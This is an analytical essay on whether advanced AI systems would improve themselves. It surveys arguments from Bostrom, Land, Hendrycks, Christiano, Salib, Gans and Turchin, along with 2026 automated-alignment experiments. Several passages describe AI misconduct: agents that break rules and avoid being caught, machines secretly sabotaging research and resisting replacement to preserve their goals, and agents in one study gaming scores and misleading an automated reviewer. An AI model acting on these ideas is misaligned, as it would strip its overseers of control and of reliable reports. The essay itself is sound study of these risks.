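A goal may not require speed. Suppose a machine's goal is to be in Africa, but its designers have not said when. It could wait for the continents to drift. People would find that stupid, because they die and get bored, but nothing in the goal rules it out. A machine in no hurry does not need a faster method, so it is unclear why it would improve itself.

One reply is that everything breaks eventually. If the machine has even a one in ten million chance of breaking down each year, it is slightly more likely to reach Africa if it leaves now. A patient machine might also start by protecting itself and Africa against meteorites, which would take a lot of engineering. A small risk therefore gives the machine some reason to hurry, though a large one, as the model showed, makes improvement less worthwhile.

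The more practical reply is that people build machines because they want results, and speed is one of the first things they ask for. This seems right, but it changes the claim. The drive now comes from the sort of goal designers would choose rather than from having any goal at all, and designers can ask for other things as well. The sceptical blog post emphasises this point. Its author argues that someone competent enough to build a world-changing paperclip machine would also have to forget to limit the time, space and energy it may use. He expected that most machines with simple goals would "just bob up and down as slowly as possible".

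Omohundro's answer about barriers applies only partly here. A locked door is an obstacle to the chess robot's goal, but a limit can be part of the goal itself. If the goal is to play as well as it can on the computer it has, with two minutes for each move, breaking into a second computer would not help. But such a limit works only if it leaves no gaps. The robot with an aversion to changing its own code found two ways round it, because the aversion did not cover building other programs. So the disagreement is partly over the engineering question of whether people can write limits into a goal that keep their intended meaning when a much more capable machine applies them.

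The argument also assumes that the machine will still have its present goal when the improvement becomes useful. Omohundro and Bostrom thought that a rational agent would normally protect its final goals. Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it afterwards, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. On this account, a perfectly rational machine might let its goals lapse.

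That would weaken the case for improving first but not refute it. If a machine has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its goal, whatever it does, then the loss affects progress towards that goal like any other interruption and adds about 0.2 to *d*. The machine keeps its improvements but may use them for a different goal.

### Randomly chosen goals

Recent philosophers have asked how much follows if we know nothing about a machine's goals. Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. One is that greater intelligence, technology or resources would be valuable to a machine, and the other is that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals.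 Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of escaping, because he also cares about other people and the law.

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible desires. He then gives her a choice between several acts and calculates whether she is more likely to choose some than others. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each, so he compares how probable those sets are. He finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

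Tarsney (2025) partly defends this view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to choose the larger position than the smaller one. If the larger position extends the smaller in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney uses "randomly chosen" to mean only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

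Self-improvement fits this account fairly well. A machine that learns to get more information out of its evidence can always ignore that information and act as before, so it loses no options and may gain some. Tarsney connects this to Good's theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Extra computing power may extend a machine's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

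Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than they seem to. The agent in Tarsney's example gives up nothing to improve, while Gallow's agent, Sia, may have to give something up, and whether the improvement is worth it depends on what she wants. Tarsney also shows that an agent will take some risk to reach a position that is larger in every direction, but the risk may have to be very small.

He also shows that we cannot always say which of two positions an agent would prefer without knowing more about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a machine can have one of two upgrades. A "veto" lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. If the machine is happy with everything except one disaster, it should take the veto, because the boost would still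 leave a one in six chance of the disaster. If it wants only one particular outcome, it should take the boost, which gives it an even chance instead of one in three. Neither upgrade is better for every goal. This problem doesn't arise in the model of the ten-year plan because that model measures capability with a single number.

The problem matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it wants. An agent with almost any goal would do better in that position than in almost any other, so a machine with a good chance of reaching it has a strong reason to try, unless trying has very serious downsides. This is close to Bostrom's special case of the first superintelligence. Where many agents of similar strength share the world, Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may be of rather little help in predicting what any of them will do.

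### Trained goals

Nobody draws a real machine's goals at random, and Thorstad thinks this undermines arguments that count possible goals. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly objects to robbing her. He could commit many crimes against her and help her in only one way, but listing more crimes does not make him more likely to want to commit one. A machine's goals likewise depend on how people trained it and how well it learns.

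His own evidence about language models is informal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in Russell's story, it refused and gave moral reasons. The exchange suggests the model does not treat an instruction as permission to ignore everything else. It is little evidence about self-improvement, because GPT-4o had no opportunity to delay a real task and make itself more capable. The model also only described how it would behave, which is weaker evidence than an actual choice.

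Experiments with much simpler systems show how training can distort the timing of investment in either direction. Thorstad describes an agent that Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) trained to harvest trees. It learned to chop as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest it depended on, which is nearly the opposite of improving first. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained another agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

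The keys are a more troubling case for anyone who expects self-improvement only to delay a machine's service to people. They were useful only for opening chests, but the agent had learned to pursue them for their own sake. A machine that learned to value its own improvement in that way would never switch to serving people. Thorstad doubts that such simple cases tell us much about language models, which learn from text on almost every subject, and GPT-4o readily generated an explanation for him of why hoarding keys would be a poor strategy. Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model a real task with a deadline and offering it an upgrade that would use up some of that time. They could then vary the deadline and see whether the model takes the upgrade only when enough time remains for the benefit to make up for the delay.

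## The view that competition favours machines that only improve themselves

Training may give different machines different goals, and some may well stop improving themselves at the switching point and begin to serve human ends. On another view, this makes no difference in the long run, because machines will compete for chips and energy, and those that use everything they have to improve themselves will eventually displace all the others.

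### Land's argument

The British philosopher Nick Land argued for this view in "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 post on his blog, *Outside in*. The post began with Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are supposed to serve some other goal. Land replied that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, 2017).

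Land had two reasons. One is that final goals have only ever arisen in nature when instrumental goals grew out of proportion. Loyalty and love, for example, presumably began as traits that helped our ancestors' genes spread. The other reason is competition. An intelligence that works on improving itself also gets better at improving itself, so it will beat any intelligence that works on anything else.

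Pollack found the claim about nature plausible, but it does little to support Land's argument. A parent doesn't love a child in order to spread genes, whatever the origin of the feeling. The agent that learned to hoard keys also turned an instrumental goal into a final one, and its new goal had nothing to do with intelligence. If instrumental goals can become many different final goals, Land's argument works only if competition eliminates all but one of them.

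Land relied on competition again in his post "Will-to-Think", which alters a familiar thought experiment. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land favoured taking it. According to Jessica Taylor's *Book Review: Xenosystems*, he saw the alternative as intentional stupidity, which would probably lose a fight.

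Land also welcomed this outcome, and dismissed human concerns as "monkey business". Pollack answered that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own goals, and he sided with human concerns. He has a point, since predicting that certain goals will win doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt them.

### Possible goals and lasting goals

Land's argument contradicts the orthogonality thesis in practice but not in logic, since Bostrom was describing only which goals are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds a stronger form, in which a strange goal causes no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so a machine that wanted paperclips should have none either. Both forms could be true even if no machine with a strange goal lasted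 for long, just as moths can be pale or dark even where birds eat the pale ones and only the dark ones survive.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay in defence of Land, accepts that a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, and that intelligence does not make a machine kind. It denies that such a narrow goal would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition, partly because keeping the goal takes effort. As the machine's understanding of physics changes, it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, while its rivals have no such burden.

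One commenter on the essay questioned whether competition favours intelligence at all. Ants are very successful without much of it, and small programs that copy themselves using very few resources might beat a few very clever machines by being fast, numerous and varied. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is true of ants, but it seems less certain for programs that can take useful parts from cleverer ones.

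### Selection among machines

Anthony Berglas gives a simple evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. In his example, a programming error removes the goal from one of several superintelligent paperclip makers, leaving it only a tendency to preserve itself. It no longer has to use resources on paperclips, so over time it becomes better at surviving than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares a goal that people give a machine to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a long time but will not right itself once it falls.

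Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety developed the argument at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He reasoned that natural selection applies to anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads, and that AI systems could meet all these conditions. They could also go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime, so selection would have plenty of time to work.

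He illustrated this with a story he called speculative. Companies adapt AI agents to their own needs, and some give them weaker rules than others. One company's agent must not break the law, while a competitor's agent must only avoid being caught. The second agent rarely breaks the law, but it outperforms the first whenever doing so is advantageous. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first, then less and less as months pass without a mistake. Eventually AI systems develop the next generation, and the ones with the fewest constraints from their original programmers improve fastest and drift furthest from what people intended. If some developers build altruistic machines, those machines lose to less altruistic ones from other developers.

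Hendrycks argued that selection would favour *selfish* machines. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, uses the word for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, whatever the systems intend. A system that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, because doing so reduces human control.

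This conclusion differs from Land's. The agents in Hendrycks's story spread because companies find them useful, so while people own the chips, an agent that served nobody would probably lose its place to a useful one. Berglas made much the same point about apple trees, which prosper because people like apples and look after the trees. A selfish machine might therefore do a great deal for people as long as its survival depended on customers. Land's outcome also requires machines to become able to get resources without pleasing anyone.

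### Two rivals

Suppose that machines have taken this step. Two of them start with equal capability, and either could double its capability each year by putting all its effort into improving itself. One does this, while the other spends a tenth of its effort on service and so improves by 90 per cent a year. If growth compounds once a year, for simplicity, the first is about 1.7 times as capable as the second after ten years and about 13 times as capable after fifty.

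The lead depends heavily on how much the second machine gives to service:

| Share spent on service | Rival's lead after 10 years | Rival's lead after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 per cent | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| 50 per cent | 18 times | 1.8 million times |

A small advantage does win eventually, as Land thought, but it can take a long time. After ten years, the machine that gives a tenth of its effort to service is still 613 times as capable as when it began. Other differences could easily matter more. If this machine's return on improvement were a ninth higher than its rival's, it could still do so and keep pace indefinitely.

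If the machine gives a fixed amount of service rather than a share of its effort, that amount soon becomes trivial as the machine grows, as it did in the ten-year plan. If it provides a tenth of its starting capability in service every year, its rival never becomes more than 1.11 times as capable. Supporting a fixed number of people at a fixed standard of living would therefore slow a fast-growing machine very little, whereas promising them a tenth of everything would make it fall further and further behind its rival.

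The same arithmetic applies to the effort of keeping a narrow goal. If working out what counts as a paperclip takes a fixed amount of effort, it will hardly put a machine at a competitive disadvantage. The 2026 essay's argument requires this effort to grow with the machine. That is possible, since a larger machine has more parts to keep working toward the same goal, but the essay does not show that it would happen. The essay does list findings that would count against its view, including that capable models keep their exact training goals through large changes in how they understand the world, and that agents devoted to intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.

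### Copying the growth strategy

The main reply to Land is that a machine with some other final goal can grow in the same way and pursue that goal later. A commenter on Berglas's post objected that a paperclip maker "must split its exponential growth" between power and paperclips, and so could never keep up with a machine that wanted only power. Another answered that a paperclip maker would choose whichever course led to the most paperclips, even if that meant behaving just like the power-seeking machine for a century.

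A machine with another goal would fall behind if it were too impatient to wait, but a machine that wants power can be impatient too. The commenter imagined a paperclip maker that values one paperclip today as much as two in a hundred years, about the same discount rate as in Ramsey's illustration. Its rival values a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow. The paperclip maker would probably win, because this contest favours patience, which either machine could have.

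Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In some board games, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a sure way of winning. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Christiano similarly assumed that whatever strategy a machine with unwanted goals might use to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they could decide later how to use.

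If such a machine controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest, the people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the machine and growing in the same way. By symmetry, the groups should together end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. Jessica Taylor had made this argument earlier, and Christiano set out to examine the assumption behind it.

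If the reply works, the machine in Berglas's story gains nothing by losing its goal. The other machines aren't making paperclips yet either, so dropping the goal saves no resources. Selection acts on what machines do, so a goal that doesn't change their behaviour during the competition doesn't put them at a disadvantage. A machine could still lose its goal by accident, but it could reduce that risk by keeping several copies of its code and comparing them.

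Christiano thought the assumption was close enough to true to be a useful starting point. He thought the most important way it could fail was that people might not be able to build capable machines that pursue their builders' goals. For example, if every very intelligent machine had the goal of making paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who wanted paperclips but a useless one for everyone else.

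Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, doubted that people could copy a strategy they could not understand. A machine that always followed its user's short-term wishes might follow mistaken ones too, and would then lose to a machine that made better plans. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes. A user could ask the machine to make money and ensure that the user remained in control of it, and leave the method to the machine. The user would then not need to copy each step, but would still have to trust a plan that only machines could check.

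### Where copying fails

Some goals require spending now. A machine that wants people to live, for example, can't put off all spending on food and medicine. Christiano gave an example in which people control 99 per cent of the world's resources but spend only a tenth of theirs on influencing the future, while a hostile machine spends all of its resources on this. The machine might then have about 10 per cent of the influence over the future instead of 1 per cent. He thought this might be a one-time advantage, which the majority could win back, perhaps by taxing those who save.

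Dai wasn't sure that the advantage would come only once, and the example of the two rivals supports his doubt. If people's machines give a tenth of their effort to service every year, the hostile machine's share of the total rises from 1 per cent to about 12 per cent after fifty years and 63 per cent after a hundred. Even so, people would start with a large majority and have decades to use it. They could also have their machines provide a fixed amount of service instead of a share of their effort, but their standard of living would then stop rising.

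Other goals depend on things that are easily damaged, such as living people. A machine that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems that people need. People could not make the same threat in return, because the machine would not care. Christiano pointed out that machines are vulnerable too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. He thought that in an extreme case people could be stored and revived later, though most would hate the idea. If a machine's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can also attack that goal by persuading the person to want something else.

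The most serious difficulty arises if the rivalry never ends. Suppose a paperclip maker has imitated a pure improver for fifty years and the two are level. If it now turns all its effort to paperclips, its rival will be twice as capable after a year and about a thousand times as capable after ten. It can't safely switch to making paperclips, and the same will be true next year, so it keeps its goal but never acts on it. If its final goal were to help people, they would be no better off than if it had never cared about them, except for whatever fixed amount of service it could spare.

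### What would end the race

The competition could end with a single winner, and a head start matters more to winning than whether a machine devotes a modest share of its resources to serving people. Suppose a machine that devotes a tenth of its resources to serving people starts a year before its rival. It stays ahead for more than twelve years, even though the rival grows faster. If it can use that time to stop the rival from growing, its goal will prevail. But a head start can also help a machine with bad goals. One commenter on Berglas's post thought this was more likely, because a machine that reliably serves people would take longer to build.

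Defenders of Land's view doubt that winning would end the pressure to improve. The 2026 essay argues that a sole ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new rivals and control its own successors. It probably would, but these tasks need not take all of its effort, and it could spend the rest making paperclips. Berglas thought that even a single machine would break up, because its parts would compete as programs do now, when a better theorem prover replaces an older one. In his example, though, the machine as a whole chooses the better prover. It would have good reason to treat a part that seized hardware for itself as a fault, and to look for such parts.

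The rivals could also agree that every machine will give, say, a tenth of its effort to service. They would then all grow by 90 per cent a year and none would fall behind. But cheating would be hard to see at first. A machine that secretly gave only a twentieth would gain a lead of less than 3 per cent in the first year, but about 30 per cent after ten years. By the time the difference showed in the machines' capabilities, the cheat might be too strong to punish, so the agreement would need inspectors who could measure how machines divide their effort. Hendrycks similarly wanted institutions that encourage cooperation, since building some safe machines would not by itself protect people from the others.

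Finally, growth may reach a limit. Suppose that no machine can become more than a thousand times as capable as the two rivals were at the start. The pure improver reaches that limit in about ten years, and the machine that gives a tenth to service reaches it less than a year later. From then on they are equally capable, and further effort on improvement is wasted.

A limit on shared resources would have a different effect. If the rivals claim chips, energy and land in proportion to their capability, the machine that gave a tenth to service ends up with about 37 per cent if everything is claimed within ten years, but only 7 per cent if that takes fifty. It could then devote its whole share to service, if it could stop its rival from taking that share.

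## The view that capable machines would hold back from improving themselves

A machine that copies a rival's growth to serve its own goal gains nothing unless it keeps that goal. Bostrom and Omohundro therefore thought a rational machine would check that each change preserved its goal before making it. Others think this check would usually fail, and that a machine able to foresee this would not change itself.

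Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) makes the fullest case for this view. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies a familiar argument for fearing advanced machines to the machines themselves, which face the successor problem just as people do. When he writes of machines' fears, he means only how a goal-seeking system would act.

The argument is that an improved version would threaten the original, that a machine would probably recognise this before it knew how to build a safe successor, and that machines wanting to hold back could do so together.

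### Why a successor might be a threat

In Salib's simplest case, a paperclip maker builds a more powerful machine and tells it to collect steel. The new machine soon starts taking apart its maker's hardware. Giving it the maker's goal may not help. In training, a machine is usually rewarded only for the paperclips it makes itself, because rewarding it for every paperclip made anywhere would teach it very little. A successor with a copy of that goal tries to make paperclips itself, so it competes with its maker for metal.

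Both machines could instead earn credit from a single shared count of paperclips, so that neither gains by beating the other. Salib thinks this could fail too, because a trained machine, like the agent that hoarded keys, may want something that merely went along with the reward instead of what its training rewarded. In his example, the first machine earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips and now values the bending. Its successor trains on the same count, discovers that casting is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but by the first machine's standards it wastes metal that could have been bent.

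People are in a similar position, because natural selection made us want food for its own sake and not in order to have descendants. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in return for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20 per cent more fertile.

A machine that edits its own code still faces this difficulty, since retraining can change its goals, just as a new machine can have different ones. It cannot simply copy its present goals into the new version, because they are spread across billions of parameters in a form that neither people nor the machine can yet read. Salib argued in an online comment, posting as petersalib, that a machine whose goals had changed would not want to undo the change, because it would want to keep its new goals.

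Exact copies need no training and start with identical goals. But if the goal is to maximise the metal that this particular machine bends, each copy is a new rival. Large groups can also behave in ways that no member intends, as companies and governments do. A little evidence of this comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found that teams of AI agents produced more effective solutions than single agents, but ones that fitted human intentions less well. This suggests that good behaviour in one agent may not carry over to a thousand, though it isn't evidence that copies would fight one another.

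Salib thought that faster hardware carried relatively little risk. He added that a machine might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities. That last worry seems remote for modest upgrades, since a chess program still plays chess on a processor twice as fast.

### Which ability comes first

A machine that is able to improve itself will hold back only if it can see the danger and cannot yet remove it. To *align* a successor is to solve the successor problem. Salib considered every order in which the three abilities could appear:

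| Order in which the abilities appear | What the machine does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the danger, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
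| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expected machines to be able to see the danger of self-improvement before they could improve themselves or align a successor, because he thought seeing the danger was easiest. A machine needs only to understand that it has goals and that a better machine might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that understanding plus the skill to do original research in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because most ways of building a more capable machine would not preserve the maker's goals. The three abilities are just as uneven among people. Most can follow the argument for the danger, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib, who wrote the first version of the paper in May 2023, added that GPT-4 could explain why one machine should worry about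 another, though it did not yet seem very good at research.

He therefore predicted that when machines reach roughly the level of an average person, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way", because they will be capable enough to see the danger but not to remove it. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

Salib did not worry much about the more dangerous orders in which these abilities might arrive. If machines learned to align successors before they learned to improve themselves, he reasoned, then alignment must be easy, and people would presumably solve it too. But people want to pass on human values, which they cannot fully state, whereas a machine only has to pass on whatever goal it has. If that goal is simple, the machine might succeed while people were still struggling, and the machines readiest to improve themselves would then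 be the ones whose goals least resemble ours. Salib could reply that training rarely produces simple goals, as his bending machine illustrates. That makes the machine's task harder, but still easier than ours.

The claim that machines would see the danger before they could improve themselves also has a gap. Salib granted that people might improve AI using narrow systems that don't understand their own goals, and he called this a serious danger. He left them out of his argument because they would not be improving themselves in the sense he meant. An owner could therefore use such a system to build its successor without the system ever considering whether the successor will share its goals.

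### Holding back together

If ninety-nine machines refuse to build a successor and the hundredth goes ahead, the successor still gets built. Salib compared this to the position of AI companies, each of which argues that stopping would only help its competitors. He thought machines might coordinate better, because the first few able to improve themselves would have few others to persuade. They might also show one another their code to prove what they intended, and a machine that met an exact copy of itself could predict the copy's choice from its own.

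He also suggested that the incentives might favor cooperation more than those of an arms race, where each side does better by building regardless of what the other does. Machines that all feared a successor might instead be in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and to act alone if they don't. The machines would then mainly need confidence that the others would hold back too.

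Showing code gives that confidence only if the other machine can understand the code, which Salib acknowledged may be a hard problem. Much the same problem makes a successor dangerous. A machine that could understand a rival's goals well enough to trust its promise would be much closer to being able to check its own successor's goals, and so would have less reason to hold back. This objection does not apply to exact copies, but machines from competing companies are unlikely to be exact copies.

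People might go on building stronger systems even if the machines held back. Salib imagined the machines sabotaging this work by spoiling researchers' data, adding bugs to code and producing false results that led nowhere. They would also have a selfish motive, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He thought such sabotage might save humanity from a mistake. But people would no longer control how effort was divided between improvement and service, because machines would secretly decide how much improvement took place. A machine that was waiting to improve itself would probably put the withheld effort into the successor problem or its own goal rather than into serving people.

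### Gans's model

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already reached a similar conclusion using economic theory. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, began with a machine that wants paperclips and can invest in technology for making them out of more kinds of material. If it invests θ units of resources, it can extract R(θ) units in total, which leaves R(θ) − θ for paperclips. Writing π for the value it gets from the resources it uses, its problem is to

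- choose θ to maximise π(R(θ) − θ), which gives R′(θ*) = 1.

The machine invests in technology until the last unit invested brings in exactly one more unit of resources. For example, if investing θ units extracts R(θ) = 20√θ units of resources, the best investment is 100 units, which extracts 200 and leaves 100 for paperclips. Investing either 81 or 121 units would leave 99.

So far the machine has improved its technology without becoming stronger than the people around it. Gans also let it buy the power to take other people's resources, and found conditions under which it would take everything. To examine how it would get that power, he assumed that a machine can improve itself only by switching on other machines with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a machine that specialises in doing so.

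Switching on such an offspring creates what he called a control problem if three conditions hold. Let *s* be the strength of the maker, *s*ₐ that of the offspring, and *f*(*z*) the resources held by someone of strength *z*:

- the maker and the offspring value different things, πₐ ≠ πₛ
- the offspring wants more than everyone up to the maker's strength holds, so the *x* that maximises πₐ(*x*) is greater than ∫₀ˢ *f*(*z*) d*z*
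- the offspring is stronger, *s*ₐ > *s*

In this model the stronger party can take whatever the weaker one has. The paperclip machine starts with a strength of zero, so any power at all would let the offspring take its resources. An offspring that wants only power spends everything on getting more and gives nothing back. The machine therefore compares what it can make alone with what it can make after losing everything, and since

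- π(R(θ*) − θ*) > π(0)

it leaves the offspring switched off. In the example, it keeps its 100 units for paperclips instead of ending up with none.

Gans's machine does switch on research offspring, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. It therefore keeps improving its methods of production and refuses only the improvements that would let it seize resources. Gans concluded that the machine would have to get its resources by voluntary trade, and so could not make people worse off. Most people might be safe, but a builder who needs steel could still lose if the machine bid up the price.

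Salib admired the paper but thought it rested on two debatable assumptions: that a machine can improve itself only by creating narrower machines specialised in gaining power, and that it cannot solve alignment. He slightly overstates the first, since Gans also allows for offspring that do research, but the objection holds because a machine that could make itself more powerful directly would have no offspring to fear. Gans admitted that the danger of a machine taking everything returns if it can bind its later versions to its original goals, and he left open whether it can.

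On alignment, he answered that the machine might tell its offspring to gather resources, hand them over and then stop. But the offspring could never be quite certain that its work was finished, so it would stay switched on and keep gathering power in case its maker needed more. Bostrom's machine that endlessly recounts its 32 paperclips has the same difficulty, and a small penalty on further effort might be enough to solve the problem. But the maker might not be able to build in such a penalty reliably, which is again the successor problem.

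### The cost of waiting

Salib's own argument doesn't rely on either assumption. It covers machines that edit themselves, and it requires only that they be temporarily unable to solve alignment. How long a machine would wait depends on how much it would lose by waiting, as the ten-year plan can illustrate.

Suppose that the return on improvement is 1, and that each year of full improvement carries a risk *g* of 0.3 that the machine ends up with a different goal and is useless for the old one. If it accepts the risk and switches to service at the best time, it can expect to provide 576 units of service, compared with 10 if it never improves. If it first spends *w* years solving the successor problem and then improves safely, the total is e^(9 − w). Waiting is better only if the solution takes less than about 2.6 years, so a machine that expects it to take longer should accept the risk. Never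 improving is best only if *g* is at least 0.9, which is roughly a 60 per cent chance of losing the goal in a single year.

However, the gamble would succeed only about one time in thirteen, when the machine still has its original goal at the switching point, and the high average comes entirely from those cases. A machine that values the first few units of service much more than the thousandth would be far more cautious, as Ramsey's family was about going without food.

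A machine with a single task can use a simpler test, given in Turchin (2018), *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. Alexey Turchin considered a machine that is trying to take over from people. It should decline extensive improvement if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is its chance of success as it is, p₂ its chance after improving, and p₃ the chance that it survives the improvement. If improvement would raise its chance of success from 30 to 90 per cent, it should go ahead as long as it is more than one-third likely to survive. If it already has an 80 per cent chance, it needs to be about 89 per cent sure. So a machine that declines to improve may be less of a threat, or it may already be strong enough to do without.

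Big risks may also be avoidable. A machine could make one small change at a time and keep the old version running on separate hardware. Turchin calls the two versions parent and child. The parent tests the child for ability, faults and goals, and must be able to switch the child off before it becomes strong enough to resist. This partly answers Salib's point that a changed machine would not want to change back, because the parent makes that decision. A machine could similarly limit the risk from copies by deleting each one as soon as it finished its task.

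Small changes also pose a problem, because the parent has to test every one. According to Turchin, showing that a new chess program is 1 per cent better takes more than 10,000 games, and a slight change in goals could be harder to detect than a slight change in playing strength. The risk of losing the original goal also grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, a hundred steps have only a 37 per cent chance of doing so.

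Turchin expected a secure machine to accept this slow pace. He thought a machine under threat of being switched off might risk a drastic change instead, and that early machines would be under the most pressure. This is a problem for Salib's plateau, which is supposed to occur among these early machines. If a machine's owners are going to replace it next year with a model that may not share its goals, it can't preserve the status quo by refusing to improve. It might still prefer to obstruct its replacement, but it would have less to lose from a risky improvement than Salib's argument suggests.

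### What the models of 2026 have done

The most capable AI models now help to develop their successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). These models can explain Salib's argument and still do the work, but this is weaker evidence against him than it first appears, because companies assign the work and train their models to carry out instructions. A model told to speed up some training code can do it without considering what goals the next model will have.

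A real test would need a model with lasting goals of its own, some reason to think that its successor would lack them, and the freedom to refuse. Nobody has run one, so we know little about what a machine would choose. Salib's prediction that progress would level off depends on machines making the decision, and the evidence shows that companies have made it so far.

There is better evidence on whether machines can solve the successor problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs, and power seeking. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried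 each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the results for the others to build on.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's behaviour and a perfect result, averaged over three to five tests. The averaging made the whole score zero if the method failed to improve on any one test. The rules disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and barred the agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The ban on copying matters here because a machine building something more capable than itself has no stronger model to copy. Most of the methods trained the small model on answers it had written itself.

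The agents found useful methods for all ten failures and closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with proposals from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

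Another experiment came closer to a machine aligning its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8, after the company's full training, closed 72 per cent. These figures may overstate how well Sonnet 5's solution worked, because they came from the same automated audit it had been optimising for.

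If machines can already do this much, the pause that Salib predicted might be short. But Sonnet 5 was passing on standards that people had chosen and already turned into tests. A machine that wanted its successor to value bent metal would need a test for that goal, and for any others it had unknowingly picked up in training. If it could write such tests, it might use the same methods to preserve goals that people never wanted.

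Chen and colleagues limited their claims to failures that researchers can already measure. They did not check whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks, and they noted that some failures might appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment much slower. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what it was doing.

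Honest researchers can also be wrong without knowing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor machines notice. Ordinary audits have already missed serious problems. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A machine that relied on similar tests might wrongly conclude that its successor was safe and go ahead with building it. Salib's argument does not cover this case, because it predicts that a machine will hold back only while it knows that it has not solved alignment.

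## The view that improvement is investment that ends up serving people

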